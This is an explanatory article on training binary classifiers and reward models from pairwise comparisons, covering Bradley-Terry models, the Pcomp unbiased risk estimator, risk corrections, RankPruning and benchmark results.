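# Learning classifiers and reward models from pairwise comparisons

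## What is a pairwise comparison, and how does it differ from a label?

A pairwise comparison is a judgement that picks one of two items, for example as the email more likely to be spam or the better answer to a question. It leaves open whether either email is spam or either answer is good. A classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, usually learns from examples that people have labelled one by one, but it can also learn from comparisons. So can a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses to a prompt and that developers use to tune chatbots. Psychologists have worked with pairwise comparisons since the 1920s.

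Online comments are a typical case. Jigsaw, a Google team that builds moderation software, asked people to read single comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and decide whether each was toxic. This was rarely easy, and readers could apply different standards. The team took majority votes, which, as many researchers pointed out, discards meaningful information. For a later contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, it instead asked raters which of two comments was more toxic. Someone unsure whether "did you even read the article?" is toxic will have little trouble saying that a death threat is worse. Contestants had to score about fourteen thousand comments so that the scores ordered each pair as the raters had. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) compares several models on the contest's data and starts from the same problem, that absolute toxicity labels are often hard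 to assign.

Although comparing two items is easier than labeling one, the answer is not always useful. Jigsaw reported much higher agreement when one comment was clearly worse than the other, but people often chose at random when both were harmless.

### Items, labels and comparisons

Write x for an item and y for its true class, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Which class counts as positive is a convention, and for comments it is the toxic one. A label is a judgement about one item on its own. A comparison is a judgement that one of two items, the winner, is more likely to be positive than the other, the loser. (When the items are a language model's answers, "better" takes the place of "more likely to be positive".)

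"More likely" refers to the positive confidence η(x), the probability that item x belongs to the positive class. It can be anywhere between 0 and 1, because the same words may be an insult in one thread and a joke in another. If x beats x′, we learn only that η(x) > η(x′). The two values might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. The winner may even be negative and the loser positive. If their confidences are 0.7 and 0.6 and their classes are independent, the chance of this is 18% (0.3 × 0.6).

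However, comparisons can vary less from judge to judge than labels do. In *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021) imagine several judges with different standards looking at the same two items. Suppose the first judge puts the items' chances of being positive at 0.8 and 0.6, the second at 0.6 and 0.4, and the third at 0.4 and 0.2. If each judge labels an item positive when its chance is above one half, the first labels both items positive, the second labels only the first item positive, and the third labels both negative, but all three rate the first item as more likely to be positive.

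The argument works when judges differ only in where they draw the line, but Jigsaw warned its contestants that different annotators may also have ordered the same pair differently. The contest also differs from the definition because its raters chose the more toxic comment, which is a judgement of degree, whereas η(x) is the probability that a comment is toxic. Degree and probability usually rise together, but a mild, unmistakable insult is almost certain to be toxic, while a remark that could be either friendly irony or vicious abuse is less certain to be toxic and, if meant as abuse, much worse.

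### Loss and classification risk

A classifier f gives each item a number whose sign determines the predicted class. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly that number fits the true class y. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, but training normally uses a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Training should minimize the classification risk R(f), which is the expected loss on a randomly drawn labelled item.

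The risk splits into a part for each class. Let π₊ and π₋ be the class priors, the shares of positive and negative items in the population, and let E₊ and E₋ stand for averages over the positive and the negative items. Then

R(f) = π₊ E₊[ℓ(f(x), +1)] + π₋ E₋[ℓ(f(x), −1)].

Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, and a classifier misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its risk, measured as the fraction of comments it misclassifies, is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065. This is only modestly better than the 0.1 risk of a program that calls every comment harmless. If half the comments were toxic, the same classifier would have a risk of 0.125, and the program would have a risk of 0.5.

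With labelled data, one can estimate both averages in the classification risk directly, one from the positive examples and the other from the negative examples. Comparisons don't sort examples into these two groups, so any method that minimises the risk from comparisons must estimate it indirectly. The usual way is to use an unbiased risk estimator, which is computed from weaker data and has an expected value equal to the classification risk.

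### Ranking, scoring and classifying

People collect comparisons for different ends, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

When items have two underlying classes, the usual measure of a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* points out that the confidence η(x) gives the best possible ranking, and so does any strictly increasing transformation of it. For example, squaring every confidence or replacing it with its log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), changes the scores but not the AUC.

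Scoring requires numbers whose sizes are meaningful. *Ruddit* (Hada et al., 2021) is a dataset of Reddit comments scored by degree of offensiveness. Annotators saw comments in small groups and picked the most and the least offensive in each. In a group of four, those two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs. The scores come from combining many such choices.

Classifying means sorting items into two classes, and for that one needs a cut-off, the score above which an item counts as positive. Take five comments, A to E, and suppose that comparisons have established their order completely: A is the most likely to be toxic, then B, C, D and E. There are 32 ways to sort five items into two classes. The order eliminates 26 of them, since it makes no sense to call B toxic and A harmless. Six remain:

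| Called toxic | Called harmless | Confidences of A, B, C, D, E that would make this sorting right |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| A | B, C, D, E | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| A, B | C, D, E | 0.70, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| A, B, C | D, E | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 |
| A, B, C, D | E | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.10 |
| A, B, C, D, E | none | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |

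"Right" here means calling an item toxic when its confidence exceeds one half, which gives the fewest mistakes on average. All six rows produce the same ten comparisons, so more comparisons among these five comments would not help anyone choose between the rows.

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, showed how well a solution to one of these tasks can be used to solve another. A good estimate of η(x) can be used directly to rank items, and applying a cut-off of one half gives a classifier. Turning a ranking into a classifier requires either knowledge of the population or a sample of labelled items. With n labelled items, one can sort them by score, try the n + 1 possible cut-offs and keep the one with the fewest errors. This sample can be smaller than the one needed to learn a classifier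 from scratch, so having a ranking first is useful in practice.

### Paired comparisons in psychology and statistics

The oldest work on comparisons used them to assign scores. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that no instrument records, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. An observer who compares the same two specimens on several occasions will not always prefer the same one, because the impression each makes fluctuates. Thurstone treated these impressions as normally distributed and estimated how far apart two specimens were in quality from how often observers preferred one to the other.

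In the simplest version, where all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, the distance is √2 times the normal deviate of the winning proportion. If A wins 76% of the time, the deviate is about 0.71, so A lies about one unit above B. If A always wins, the formula gives no finite distance. The unit is the spread of the impressions that a single specimen makes. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called this unit "frankly subjective".

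The most common model today replaces the normal curve with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each item has a hidden score r, and x beats x′ with probability σ(r(x) − r(x′)), so an item that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time. The model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to an earlier paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, from the late 1920s, and note that in practice it and Thurstone's model usually give very similar fits.

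Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls coming to the subject through tests of taste and smell, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters tire if they face many samples at once. In a small example from the 1952 work, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with the first judge and seven with the second. Pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which looks like near indifference, although the judges had clear and conflicting tastes. Thurstone had already held that pooling a group's judgements was safe only if prejudices did not split the group.

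These scores also have no fixed zero. Thurstone chose one specimen as the origin and called the choice arbitrary. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every item's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the scores as identifiable only up to an additive constant. This hardly matters for a league table or a handwriting scale. But a classifier needs a cut-off, and a scale with no fixed zero offers no natural place for one, which is the same problem as with the five comments.

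### Weakly supervised classification

Thurstone and Bradley estimated scores for a set of specimens that people had actually compared. A classifier has to deal with new items, so it needs a rule that works from an item's features, and the second line of work is about learning such rules from poor data. Weakly supervised learning is the general name for training with incomplete or indirect labels. *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (2026) divides the field according to whether the supervision concerns single items or pairs. Comparisons belong with the pairs, and their nearest relatives are these:

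- Positive-unlabelled learning uses a set of known positives together with a set of items of unknown class, which suits cases where negatives are hard to collect.
- Unlabelled-unlabelled learning uses two sets of items with no labels at all, on condition that positives make up a larger share of one set than of the other.
- Similar/dissimilar learning uses pairs for which someone has said whether the two items share a class, without saying which class it is.

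*On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier from Only Unlabeled Data* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves that an unbiased estimate of an arbitrary classifier's risk is possible from two unlabelled sets with different class priors, but not from a single unlabelled set.

Work on pairs in this tradition began with similarity. Bao, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data*, considered sensitive subjects such as religion and politics, where people hesitate to state their own position but might answer "Which person do you have the same belief as?" Earlier researchers had used such pairs to guide clustering, which groups the data at hand. Bao and colleagues instead used them to estimate the classification risk, which let them train a classifier that also applies to people outside the data. Shimada, Bao and colleagues (2019), in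 *Classification from Pairwise Similarities/Dissimilarities and Unlabeled Data via Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended the method to pairs from different classes.

Similarity labels have two weaknesses that comparisons avoid. First, if an item is as likely to be positive as negative, a judge cannot reliably say whether it shares a class with another item. Feng and colleagues give this as their reason for using comparisons. A judge can still tell that a borderline comment is milder than a threat. Second, similarity labels don't show which group is positive, because every similar pair would still be similar if the two classes were swapped. Bao and colleagues use the class prior, π₊, to identify the positive group, but their formula divides by 2π₊ − 1, which is zero when the classes are equally common. A comparison records which item ranks higher, and swapping the classes would reverse that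 order.

Earlier methods trained classifiers on comparisons plus some ordinary labels. Feng and colleagues used only comparisons and called this pairwise comparison classification, or Pcomp. They split up the pairs, putting all the winners in one set and all the losers in another. Both sets contain positives and negatives, but the winners include a larger share of positives, so the two unlabelled sets have different class priors.

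## How can a classifier be trained from comparisons alone?

Pcomp's sets of winners and losers each mix positives and negatives, but if we know the share of positives in each set, we can work back from the two mixtures to the two classes. Those shares depend on how the comparisons were made, so Feng and colleagues start by modeling the person who makes them.

### How the comparisons arise

In one model, a labeller draws two items, x and x′, independently from the population and knows their true classes, y and y′. If y = −1 and y′ = +1, the labeller discards the pair. The labeller keeps every other pair in the order drawn, recording x as the winner and x′ as the loser. The learner receives the ordered pairs without the classes.

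The comparison defined earlier was between the confidences η(x) and η(x′), but Feng and colleagues let the labeller compare classes instead, because confidences are much harder to obtain. They also argue that classes of (−1, +1) would contradict η(x) ≥ η(x′), but that is only true when an item's content determines its class. Otherwise x can have the higher confidence and still be negative while x′ is positive, and the model removes those pairs. The model also puts two items of the same class in random order, so the "winner" between two positives is the one that came first.

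What the model offers in exchange is simple arithmetic. Two independent draws are both positive with probability π₊², both negative with probability π₋², and positive-then-negative or negative-then-positive with probability π₊π₋ each. Discarding the last kind leaves a share K = 1 − π₊π₋ of all pairs. The winner is positive in the first and third cases, whose probabilities add up to π₊² + π₊π₋ = π₊. The loser is positive only if both items are. So

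share of winners that are positive: θ = π₊ / K

share of losers that are positive: θ′ = π₊² / K.

If the classes are equally common, 100 draws give 25 pairs of each kind on average. The labeller discards 25, and of the 75 that remain, 50 have a positive winner and 25 have a positive loser.

| Class prior π₊ | Pairs kept | Winners that are positive | Losers that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 11% | 1% |
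| 0.2 | 84% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 95% | 76% |

When positives are rare, most winners are negative, because most pairs consist of two negatives and one of them has to come first.

Since the labeller looks at nothing but the classes, a positive winner is an ordinary random positive, and likewise for the other combinations. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of items in the two classes. The winners and losers then have the distributions

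p_W = (π₊ p₊ + π₋² p₋) / K

p_L = (π₊² p₊ + π₋ p₋) / K.

### The naive method

Training an ordinary classifier can go wrong if we take the obvious approach of labelling every winner positive and every loser negative. For example, suppose 10% of comments are insults, of which 80% are toxic; 30% are sarcastic remarks, of which 30% are toxic; and 60% are ordinary remarks, of which 5% are toxic. Overall, 20% of comments are toxic. If the classifier can recognise only the kind of comment, the best it can do is flag just the insults, which misclassifies 14% of comments.

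If the labeller draws 1,000 pairs, the expected result is 160 discarded pairs and these 840 winners and 840 losers:

| Kind of comment | η(x) | Winners | Losers | Winners per loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.80 | 96 | 36 | 2.67 |
| Sarcastic remarks | 0.30 | 258 | 228 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary remarks | 0.05 | 486 | 576 | 0.84 |

The naive classifier flags whatever is more common among winners than among losers, so it flags sarcasm along with insults. It is wrong about 26% of comments, while a classifier that flagged nothing would be wrong about only 20%.

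The same thing happens in general. With equal numbers of winners and losers, the ideal naive classifier calls x positive when p_W(x) > p_L(x). Subtracting one mixture from the other gives

p_W(x) − p_L(x) = π₊π₋ (p₊(x) − p₋(x)) / K,

so the condition is simply p₊(x) > p₋(x). By Bayes' rule, p₊(x) is proportional to η(x)/π₊ and p₋(x) to (1 − η(x))/π₋. The first exceeds the second exactly when η(x) > π₊. The naive cut-off therefore sits at the class prior, where it should sit at one half. Everything with a confidence between the two ends up in the wrong class, as the sarcastic remarks did.

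The ranking survives, however. The ratio of winners to losers at x works out as

p_W(x) / p_L(x) = (π₋ + π₊ η(x)) / (1 − π₋ η(x)),

which rises steadily with η(x). A naive classifier with enough data puts items in the correct order and cuts the list in the wrong place, unless the classes are balanced, in which case the prior is one half and both are right.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for any two contaminated sets. Their key quantity is the balanced error, the average of the error rate on positives and the error rate on negatives. Let α be the share of negatives in the supposedly positive set and β the share of positives in the supposedly negative one. A classifier's balanced error on the contaminated sets is then

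(1 − α − β) × (its true balanced error) + (α + β)/2.

This relation is linear, so a classifier that minimises one side also minimises the other, and the same formula holds for the AUC. The classifier with the lowest balanced error thresholds η at the class prior, π₊. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) derives the same threshold from the lowest achievable balanced error, which is half the average of the smaller of η/π₊ and (1 − η)/π₋. These two quantities are equal at η = π₊.

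In the comment example, α is 76% and β is 5%, so the line has a slope of 0.19 and a perfect classifier would still appear wrong about 40% of the time. The contamination doesn't change which classifier is best, but it makes the best one harder to identify. On the naive labels, flagging insults and sarcasm has an error rate of 44.6%, and flagging insults alone has one of 46.4%, so a small sample could easily reverse their order.

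This method is enough for someone who cares equally about the error rates in both classes, or only about the order. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is essentially the only measure with this immunity to arbitrary contamination. Minimising the ordinary classification risk requires more than this method.

### An unbiased estimate of the risk

The formulas for p_W and p_L are two linear equations in two unknowns, p₊ and p₋. Multiply the losers' equation by π₋ and subtract it from the winners'. The p₋ terms cancel, and what remains is

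p_W − π₋ p_L = π₊ p₊.

In the same way,

p_L − π₊ p_W = π₋ p₋.

The table of comments confirms the first of these. Insults are 96 of the 840 winners and 36 of the losers. This gives (96 − 0.8 × 36)/840 = 0.08, which is the share of all comments that are toxic insults.

The quantities π₊p₊ and π₋p₋ are exactly what the classification risk averages over. Putting them into the formula for R(f) and collecting the terms for winners and losers gives the result that Feng and colleagues prove:

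R(f) = E_W[ℓ(f(x), +1) − π₊ ℓ(f(x), −1)] + E_L[ℓ(f(x′), −1) − π₋ ℓ(f(x′), +1)].

Here E_W and E_L are averages over winners and losers. Replacing them with sample averages over n pairs gives an unbiased estimator of the risk for any loss and any fixed classifier. The naive method uses only the two added terms. The two subtracted terms remove the contribution of examples from the wrong class. For example, a winner from the negative class adds a loss that should not be counted, and the losers, which are mostly negative, are used to estimate the size of that loss.

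For a calculation by hand, take the loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the classifier that flags only insults. It flags 96 winners and leaves 744, and it flags 36 losers and leaves 804. The estimate is

(744 − 0.2 × 96 + 36 − 0.8 × 804) / 840 = 0.14,

the true risk. For the classifier that also flags sarcasm, the calculation is (486 − 0.2 × 354 + 264 − 0.8 × 576)/840 = 0.26, also correct. The estimator has compared the two classifiers properly without a single label, although it did need the number 0.2, which has to come from somewhere.

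In the large-sample limit, the classifier that minimises this estimate flags x when the ratio of winners to losers exceeds (1 + π₋)/(1 + π₊). The comparisons determine the ratio, and the prior sets the threshold. For a prior of 0.2, the threshold is 1.5, so the classifier flags the insults (2.67) but not the sarcastic remarks (1.13). Wrongly assuming that the classes are balanced would lower the threshold to 1, which gives the naive classifier.

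The formula also depends on how the labeller handles (−1, +1) pairs. Feng and colleagues mention that the labeller could reverse such a pair and keep it, but their derivation assumes that the labeller discards it. If the labeller reversed these pairs, 36% of winners in the comment example would be toxic, up from 24%, and the formula would give 0.08 as the risk of flagging only insults. Redoing the algebra for reversed pairs would correct this, giving π₊p₊ = ((1 + π₊)p_W − π₋p_L)/2 and a matching expression for the negatives.

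Raters who actually compare confidences are a bigger problem. Suppose they always rank insults above sarcasm and sarcasm above ordinary remarks, choose at random when both comments are of the same kind, and keep every pair. A thousand pairs would then have 190 insults, 450 sarcastic remarks and 360 ordinary ones as winners, against 10, 150 and 840 as losers. The formula gives a risk of −0.01 for flagging only insults and −0.28 for flagging sarcasm as well. Risk can't be negative, and the worse classifier gets the lower estimate no matter how many pairs one collects. *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* defines comparisons by confidence in this way, without discarding any pairs, and still describes the estimator as unbiased. The estimator is unbiased for the labeller in Feng and colleagues' model, but not necessarily for raters who compare confidences.

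### Overfitting and risk correction

Even with the right kind of data, the negative terms cause trouble in training. They let the loss fall below zero, which a loss normally cannot do, so a network can keep lowering it even after fitting the training set perfectly.

Consider a single pair, and let the network give the winner a score of s and the loser a score of −s. With the logistic loss, the pair's contribution to the estimated risk simplifies to

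log(1 + exp(−s)) − s,

whatever the class prior. This is 0.69 at s = 0, −0.69 at s = 1 and −1.87 at s = 2, and from there it falls by about one for every further point of s. Training can push the estimate as low as it likes by moving the two scores apart.

The classifier in the comment example could not exploit this because it had to give all sarcastic remarks the same score, and sarcastic remarks appear among both winners and losers. A large neural network can memorise each comment and give every winner a high score and every loser a low one. If risk is measured as the error rate, the network's estimated risk would be −π₊ − π₋ = −1, or minus 100%, even though it would mostly have learned which comments happened to come first in their pairs.

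Feng and colleagues borrow a remedy that Lu and colleagues had developed in 2020 for learning from two unlabelled sets. They first regroup the four terms by class instead of by winner and loser:

A = average of [ℓ(f(x), +1) − π₋ ℓ(f(x′), +1)]

B = average of [ℓ(f(x′), −1) − π₊ ℓ(f(x), −1)].

A estimates the part of the risk that comes from positive items, and B estimates the part that comes from negative items. Neither true value can be below zero, so if A or B is negative, that estimate is too low. The corrected estimator is g(A) + g(B), where g is either the ReLU function, max(0, z), or the absolute value, |z|.

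When A is negative, ReLU replaces it with zero and has no slope, so training stops pushing A down but does nothing to bring it back. The absolute value reverses the slope, so training pushes A back up towards zero. If the loss counts plain mistakes, the network that memorised everything has A = −π₋ and B = −π₊. Its total is then 0 under ReLU, the best possible score, but 1 under the absolute value, which is as bad as getting every item wrong.

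Both corrections bias the estimator upward, since g(z) is never smaller than z, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. Whether they help seems to depend on the setting. Feng and colleagues found that they helped deep networks and made little difference to linear models, which cannot memorise much. *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* reports that the corrections mostly lowered the accuracy of Pcomp in its tests with a prior of 0.7.

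Related methods have the same difficulty. Some require more than the order of two items, such as the difference between their confidences, and *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) gives a separate unbiased estimator and correction for that setting. *Learning from Similarity-Confidence and Confidence-Difference* (2025) tested two corrections, the absolute value and ReLU, on an estimator that combines confidence differences with the probability that two items share a class. The absolute value raised accuracy, but with ReLU the combination did worse than either kind of data alone.

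### How the error shrinks with more comparisons

For the uncorrected estimator there is a guarantee. Let F be the set of classifiers under consideration, f* the one with the lowest true risk, and f̂ the one with the lowest estimated risk on n pairs. Feng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ 4λ(1 + π₊) C_W + 4λ(1 + π₋) C_L + 6M √(log(8/δ) / (2n)).

The left side measures how much worse the result is with n comparisons than with perfect knowledge. On the right, λ is the steepest slope of the loss and M is its largest value. C_W and C_L are Rademacher complexities, which measure how closely classifiers in F can match n random coin flips on the winners and losers, respectively. A set of classifiers flexible enough to memorise noise has a high complexity, so the bound is weak in the same situation where the negative terms cause harm. The theorem also assumes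 that all scores stay within a fixed range, which rules out the endless fall described above.

For many common sets of classifiers, both complexities and the last term shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The whole bound then does too, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Without further assumptions, this is the best general rate for this kind of training, even with ordinary labels. Using comparisons instead of labels therefore increases the bound by a constant factor but doesn't change the rate.

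With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.096 for 10,000 pairs and 0.048 for 40,000. If 10% of comments are toxic, flagging nothing has a risk of only 0.1, so a bound of 0.096 guarantees very little. Real performance is usually much better than such bounds, but rare positives make the task harder, as the table of mixtures suggests. At a prior of 0.1, the shares of positives among winners and losers differ by 10 percentage points, compared with 33 when the classes are balanced.

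The estimator's weights are 1, π₊ and π₋, so they stay bounded for every class prior. Comparisons work best when the classes are balanced, which is where the similarity method of Bao and colleagues fails.

### Comparisons as noisy labels

A second way to repair the naive method is to keep the labels "positive" for winners and "negative" for losers, accept that many are wrong, and try to find the wrong ones. Many methods from the large literature on noisy labels need to know how often the labels are wrong. For comparisons, that rate follows from how the data are generated.

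Two kinds of rate matter. One is the share of each set that has the wrong label, which is 1 − θ for winners and θ′ for losers. The other starts from the true class and asks how often an item ends up in the wrong set. Positive items occur among winners and losers in the proportion π₊ to π₊², so the chance that a positive item is a loser is

ρ₊ = π₊ / (1 + π₊),

and the chance that a negative item is a winner is

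ρ₋ = π₋ / (1 + π₋).

When the classes are balanced, one third of the positives are losers and one third of the negatives are winners. In the comment example, 40 of the 240 toxic comments are losers (17%) and 640 of the 1,440 harmless ones are winners (44%).

Feng and colleagues use these rates in RankPruning, a method for noisy labels that Northcutt, Wu and Chuang published in 2017. The current classifier scores all winners and all losers. A share θ of the winners should be positive, so the method keeps the share θ with the highest scores and drops the rest. From the losers it keeps the share 1 − θ′ with the lowest scores. It then trains on the items it kept, weighting winners by 1/(1 − ρ₊) and losers by 1/(1 − ρ₋) to make up for those it dropped. The selection should improve as the classifier does, which is why Feng and colleagues call the estimator progressive. The estimator contains no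 negative terms, so its value cannot fall below zero.

The method works as intended if every positive item scores higher than every negative one, which is called the separability condition. It then keeps exactly the winners that are positive and the losers that are negative.

When classes overlap, no classifier can meet this condition. In the comment example, the method would keep the 200 highest-scoring winners. If the classifier ranked the three kinds of comment correctly, these would be all 96 insults and 104 of the sarcastic remarks, and only about 116 of the 200 would be toxic. That is 58%, much better than the 24% among all winners but still far from all of them. Feng and colleagues recommend comparisons partly for tasks where classes overlap and labellers disagree, but this method is weakest on those tasks. It is better suited to tasks where a good enough network could tell the classes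 apart almost perfectly, as with pictures of digits.

A smaller problem is that the weights distort the risk, although Feng and colleagues state that under separability the estimator equals the classification risk. A share π₊/K of winners is positive and each has a weight of 1/(1 − ρ₊) = 1 + π₊, so the positive part of the risk is too large by a factor of (1 + π₊)/K. The negative part is too large by a factor of (1 + π₋)/K. With balanced classes both factors are 2, and doubling the risk doesn't change which classifier minimises it. With a prior of 0.2 they are 1.43 and 2.14, so mistakes on positives count for too little relative to mistakes on negatives. This happens because some pairs are discarded, and the noise rates describe the remaining pool of winners and losers, in which only 14% of the comments are toxic, rather than the population, in which 20% are. Multiplying both kept parts by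 K instead of by the two weights would give the correct risk. The error hardly matters for a classifier that separates the classes, since both parts can then be close to zero, but it matters more when separability fails.

RankPruning has a circular element as well. The classifier chooses its own training data, so an early mistake can confirm itself: a harmless comment with a high score stays in the positive set and teaches the classifier to score similar comments highly. To dampen this, Feng and colleagues add a teacher model, an idea from Mean Teacher, a method for training with few labels. The teacher has the same architecture as the classifier, and its parameters are a running average of the classifier's:

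teacher now = a × (teacher before) + (1 − a) × (classifier now),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.99, say, each training step moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the current classifier, so that brief swings largely cancel out. Training then adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two models' outputs. This keeps the classifier close to its own recent average and makes the selection steadier. The combination, Pcomp-Teacher, was the most accurate method in most of their tests with neural networks, though not always with linear models.

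Feng and colleagues also prove an error bound for RankPruning, which its inventors had not proved. The bound shrinks at the same 1/√n rate, but its proof relies on the equality between estimator and risk. The bound therefore also requires the separability condition and, for unbalanced classes, has the same problem with the weights.

### Winners and losers as two unlabelled sets

The unbiased estimator can also be reached without mentioning comparisons, from the result of Lu and colleagues on two unlabelled sets. Call the shares of positives in the two sets θ and θ′, and let E₁ and E₂ be averages over them. Their formula is

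R(f) = E₁[a ℓ(f(x), +1) − b ℓ(f(x), −1)] + E₂[c ℓ(f(x), −1) − d ℓ(f(x), +1)],

with the weights

a = (1 − θ′)π₊ / (θ − θ′), b = θ′π₋ / (θ − θ′),

c = θπ₋ / (θ − θ′), d = (1 − θ)π₊ / (θ − θ′).

For comparisons, θ = π₊/K and θ′ = π₊²/K, so θ − θ′ = π₊π₋/K. The complements are 1 − θ = π₋²/K and 1 − θ′ = π₋/K. Substituting these gives a = 1, b = π₊, c = 1 and d = π₋, which are the weights of the Pcomp estimator.

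Other kinds of weak supervision fit the same formula with other shares:

| Supervision | Positives in the two sets when π₊ = 0.5 | Positives in the two sets when π₊ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known positives and unlabelled items | 100% and 50% | 100% and 20% |
| Winners and losers of comparisons | 67% and 33% | 24% and 5% |
| Items from similar pairs and unlabelled items | 50% and 50% | 6% and 20% |

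The last row shows why similar pairs fail for balanced classes. Both sets then have the same composition, and θ − θ′ is zero.

*Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) extends this approach to fifteen settings, including Pcomp. In each setting, a matrix describes how the clean classes mix into the observed data. For Pcomp and similar settings, inverting the matrix recovers the risk. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) uses the same inversion to check whether a trained classifier's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies in various subgroups, and it includes a formula for Pcomp.

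The comparison formula treats winners and losers as two unlabelled sets. Each of its terms involves either a winner or a loser, never both, so shuffling the losers to give every winner a new partner would not change the estimate. The method uses the fact that an item won or lost but ignores which item it was compared with. For example, a win over a death threat counts the same as a win over a thank-you note. Under the labeller model, ignoring the pairing loses no information about the mixtures, but a human judge's choice between two particular comments usually contains more information than which one won and which one lost.

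Comparisons reduce what one has to know in advance. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that minimising the classification error from two contaminated sets requires three numbers: the share of positives in each set (θ and θ′) and the class prior (π₊) of the population on which the classifier will be used. For two arbitrary collections of comments, all three could be unknown. Under the Pcomp data process, θ and θ′ can both be calculated from π₊, so only the class prior has to be found.

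## How well do these classifiers work, and how realistic are the tests?

On image benchmarks, the best classifiers trained from comparisons alone correctly classify about 60% to 96% of test images, depending on the dataset and study. Classifiers trained on ordinary labels usually reach 87% to 99%. Researchers generated all of these comparisons by computer from already labeled datasets, so the figures mostly measure how well a method works when its assumptions hold.

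### The first experiments

Feng and colleagues took eight datasets with nine or ten classes each and merged the classes into two. In MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, even digits became positive and odd digits negative. In CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, animals became positive and vehicles negative. They trained neural networks on four large image datasets, with 20,000 to 30,000 examples each, and linear models on four smaller datasets, with 400 to 5,000. Three of the small datasets contain digits, and the fourth, CNAE-9, contains business descriptions of Brazilian companies. Feng and colleagues set the class prior to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, gave every method its value, and averaged the accuracy over five rounds of sampling and training.

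The linear models had these accuracies:

| Dataset | Method | π₊ = 0.2 | π₊ = 0.5 | π₊ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | Naive | 75.2% | 91.3% | 73.1% |
| USPS | Unbiased estimator | 92.2% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Pendigits | Naive | 63.9% | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Pendigits | Unbiased estimator | 86.7% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| Optdigits | Naive | 70.5% | 83.4% | 55.4% |
| Optdigits | Unbiased estimator | 88.1% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
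| CNAE-9 | Naive | 62.9% | 77.3% | 62.1% |
| CNAE-9 | Unbiased estimator | 80.6% | 76.3% | 84.0% |

The results on USPS closely match the theory. The naive method, which sets its cut-off at the class prior, lost about 17 points at priors of 0.2 and 0.8 and nothing at 0.5. If the test set has the same prior as the training data, always picking the larger class gets 80% right at 0.2 and 0.8. The naive method did worse than that on all four datasets.

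Pendigits is an exception. With balanced classes the two methods have the same ideal cut-off, yet the naive method scored 8.5 points lower. Part of this gap may be chance, since the naive method's accuracy varied much more between runs. But the two methods are only guaranteed to agree if the model can represent the best possible classifier, and a linear model cannot separate odd digits from even ones very well. Among imperfect linear classifiers, the one with the lowest logistic loss on the noisy labels can differ from the one with the lowest loss on the corrected estimate.

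With neural networks, the negative terms in the unbiased estimator greatly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a prior of 0.2, the unbiased estimator reached 58.4%, compared with 83.3% for the absolute-value correction and 81.2% for the ReLU correction. Pcomp-Teacher reached 95% to 96% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 84.1%, 79.5% and 84.4% on CIFAR-10 at the three priors.

The naive networks' results are harder to explain. On Fashion-MNIST with balanced classes, their accuracy was 45.7%, which is worse than chance. The cut-off can't be the reason, because it is correct when the classes are balanced. Overfitting is not a good explanation either. Two thirds of the training labels were right, so a network that memorised them should still have been right on roughly two thirds of the test images. Something else probably went wrong with this baseline, so the large margins over it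 are little evidence of how good the better methods are.

### Asking how much more likely

Each pair can provide more information if the labeller reports the size of the difference. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference*, assume that the labeller draws two items at random and reports d = η(x) − η(x′). Their estimator counts x as positive with weight π₊ + d and as negative with weight π₋ − d. It reverses the signs of d for x′.

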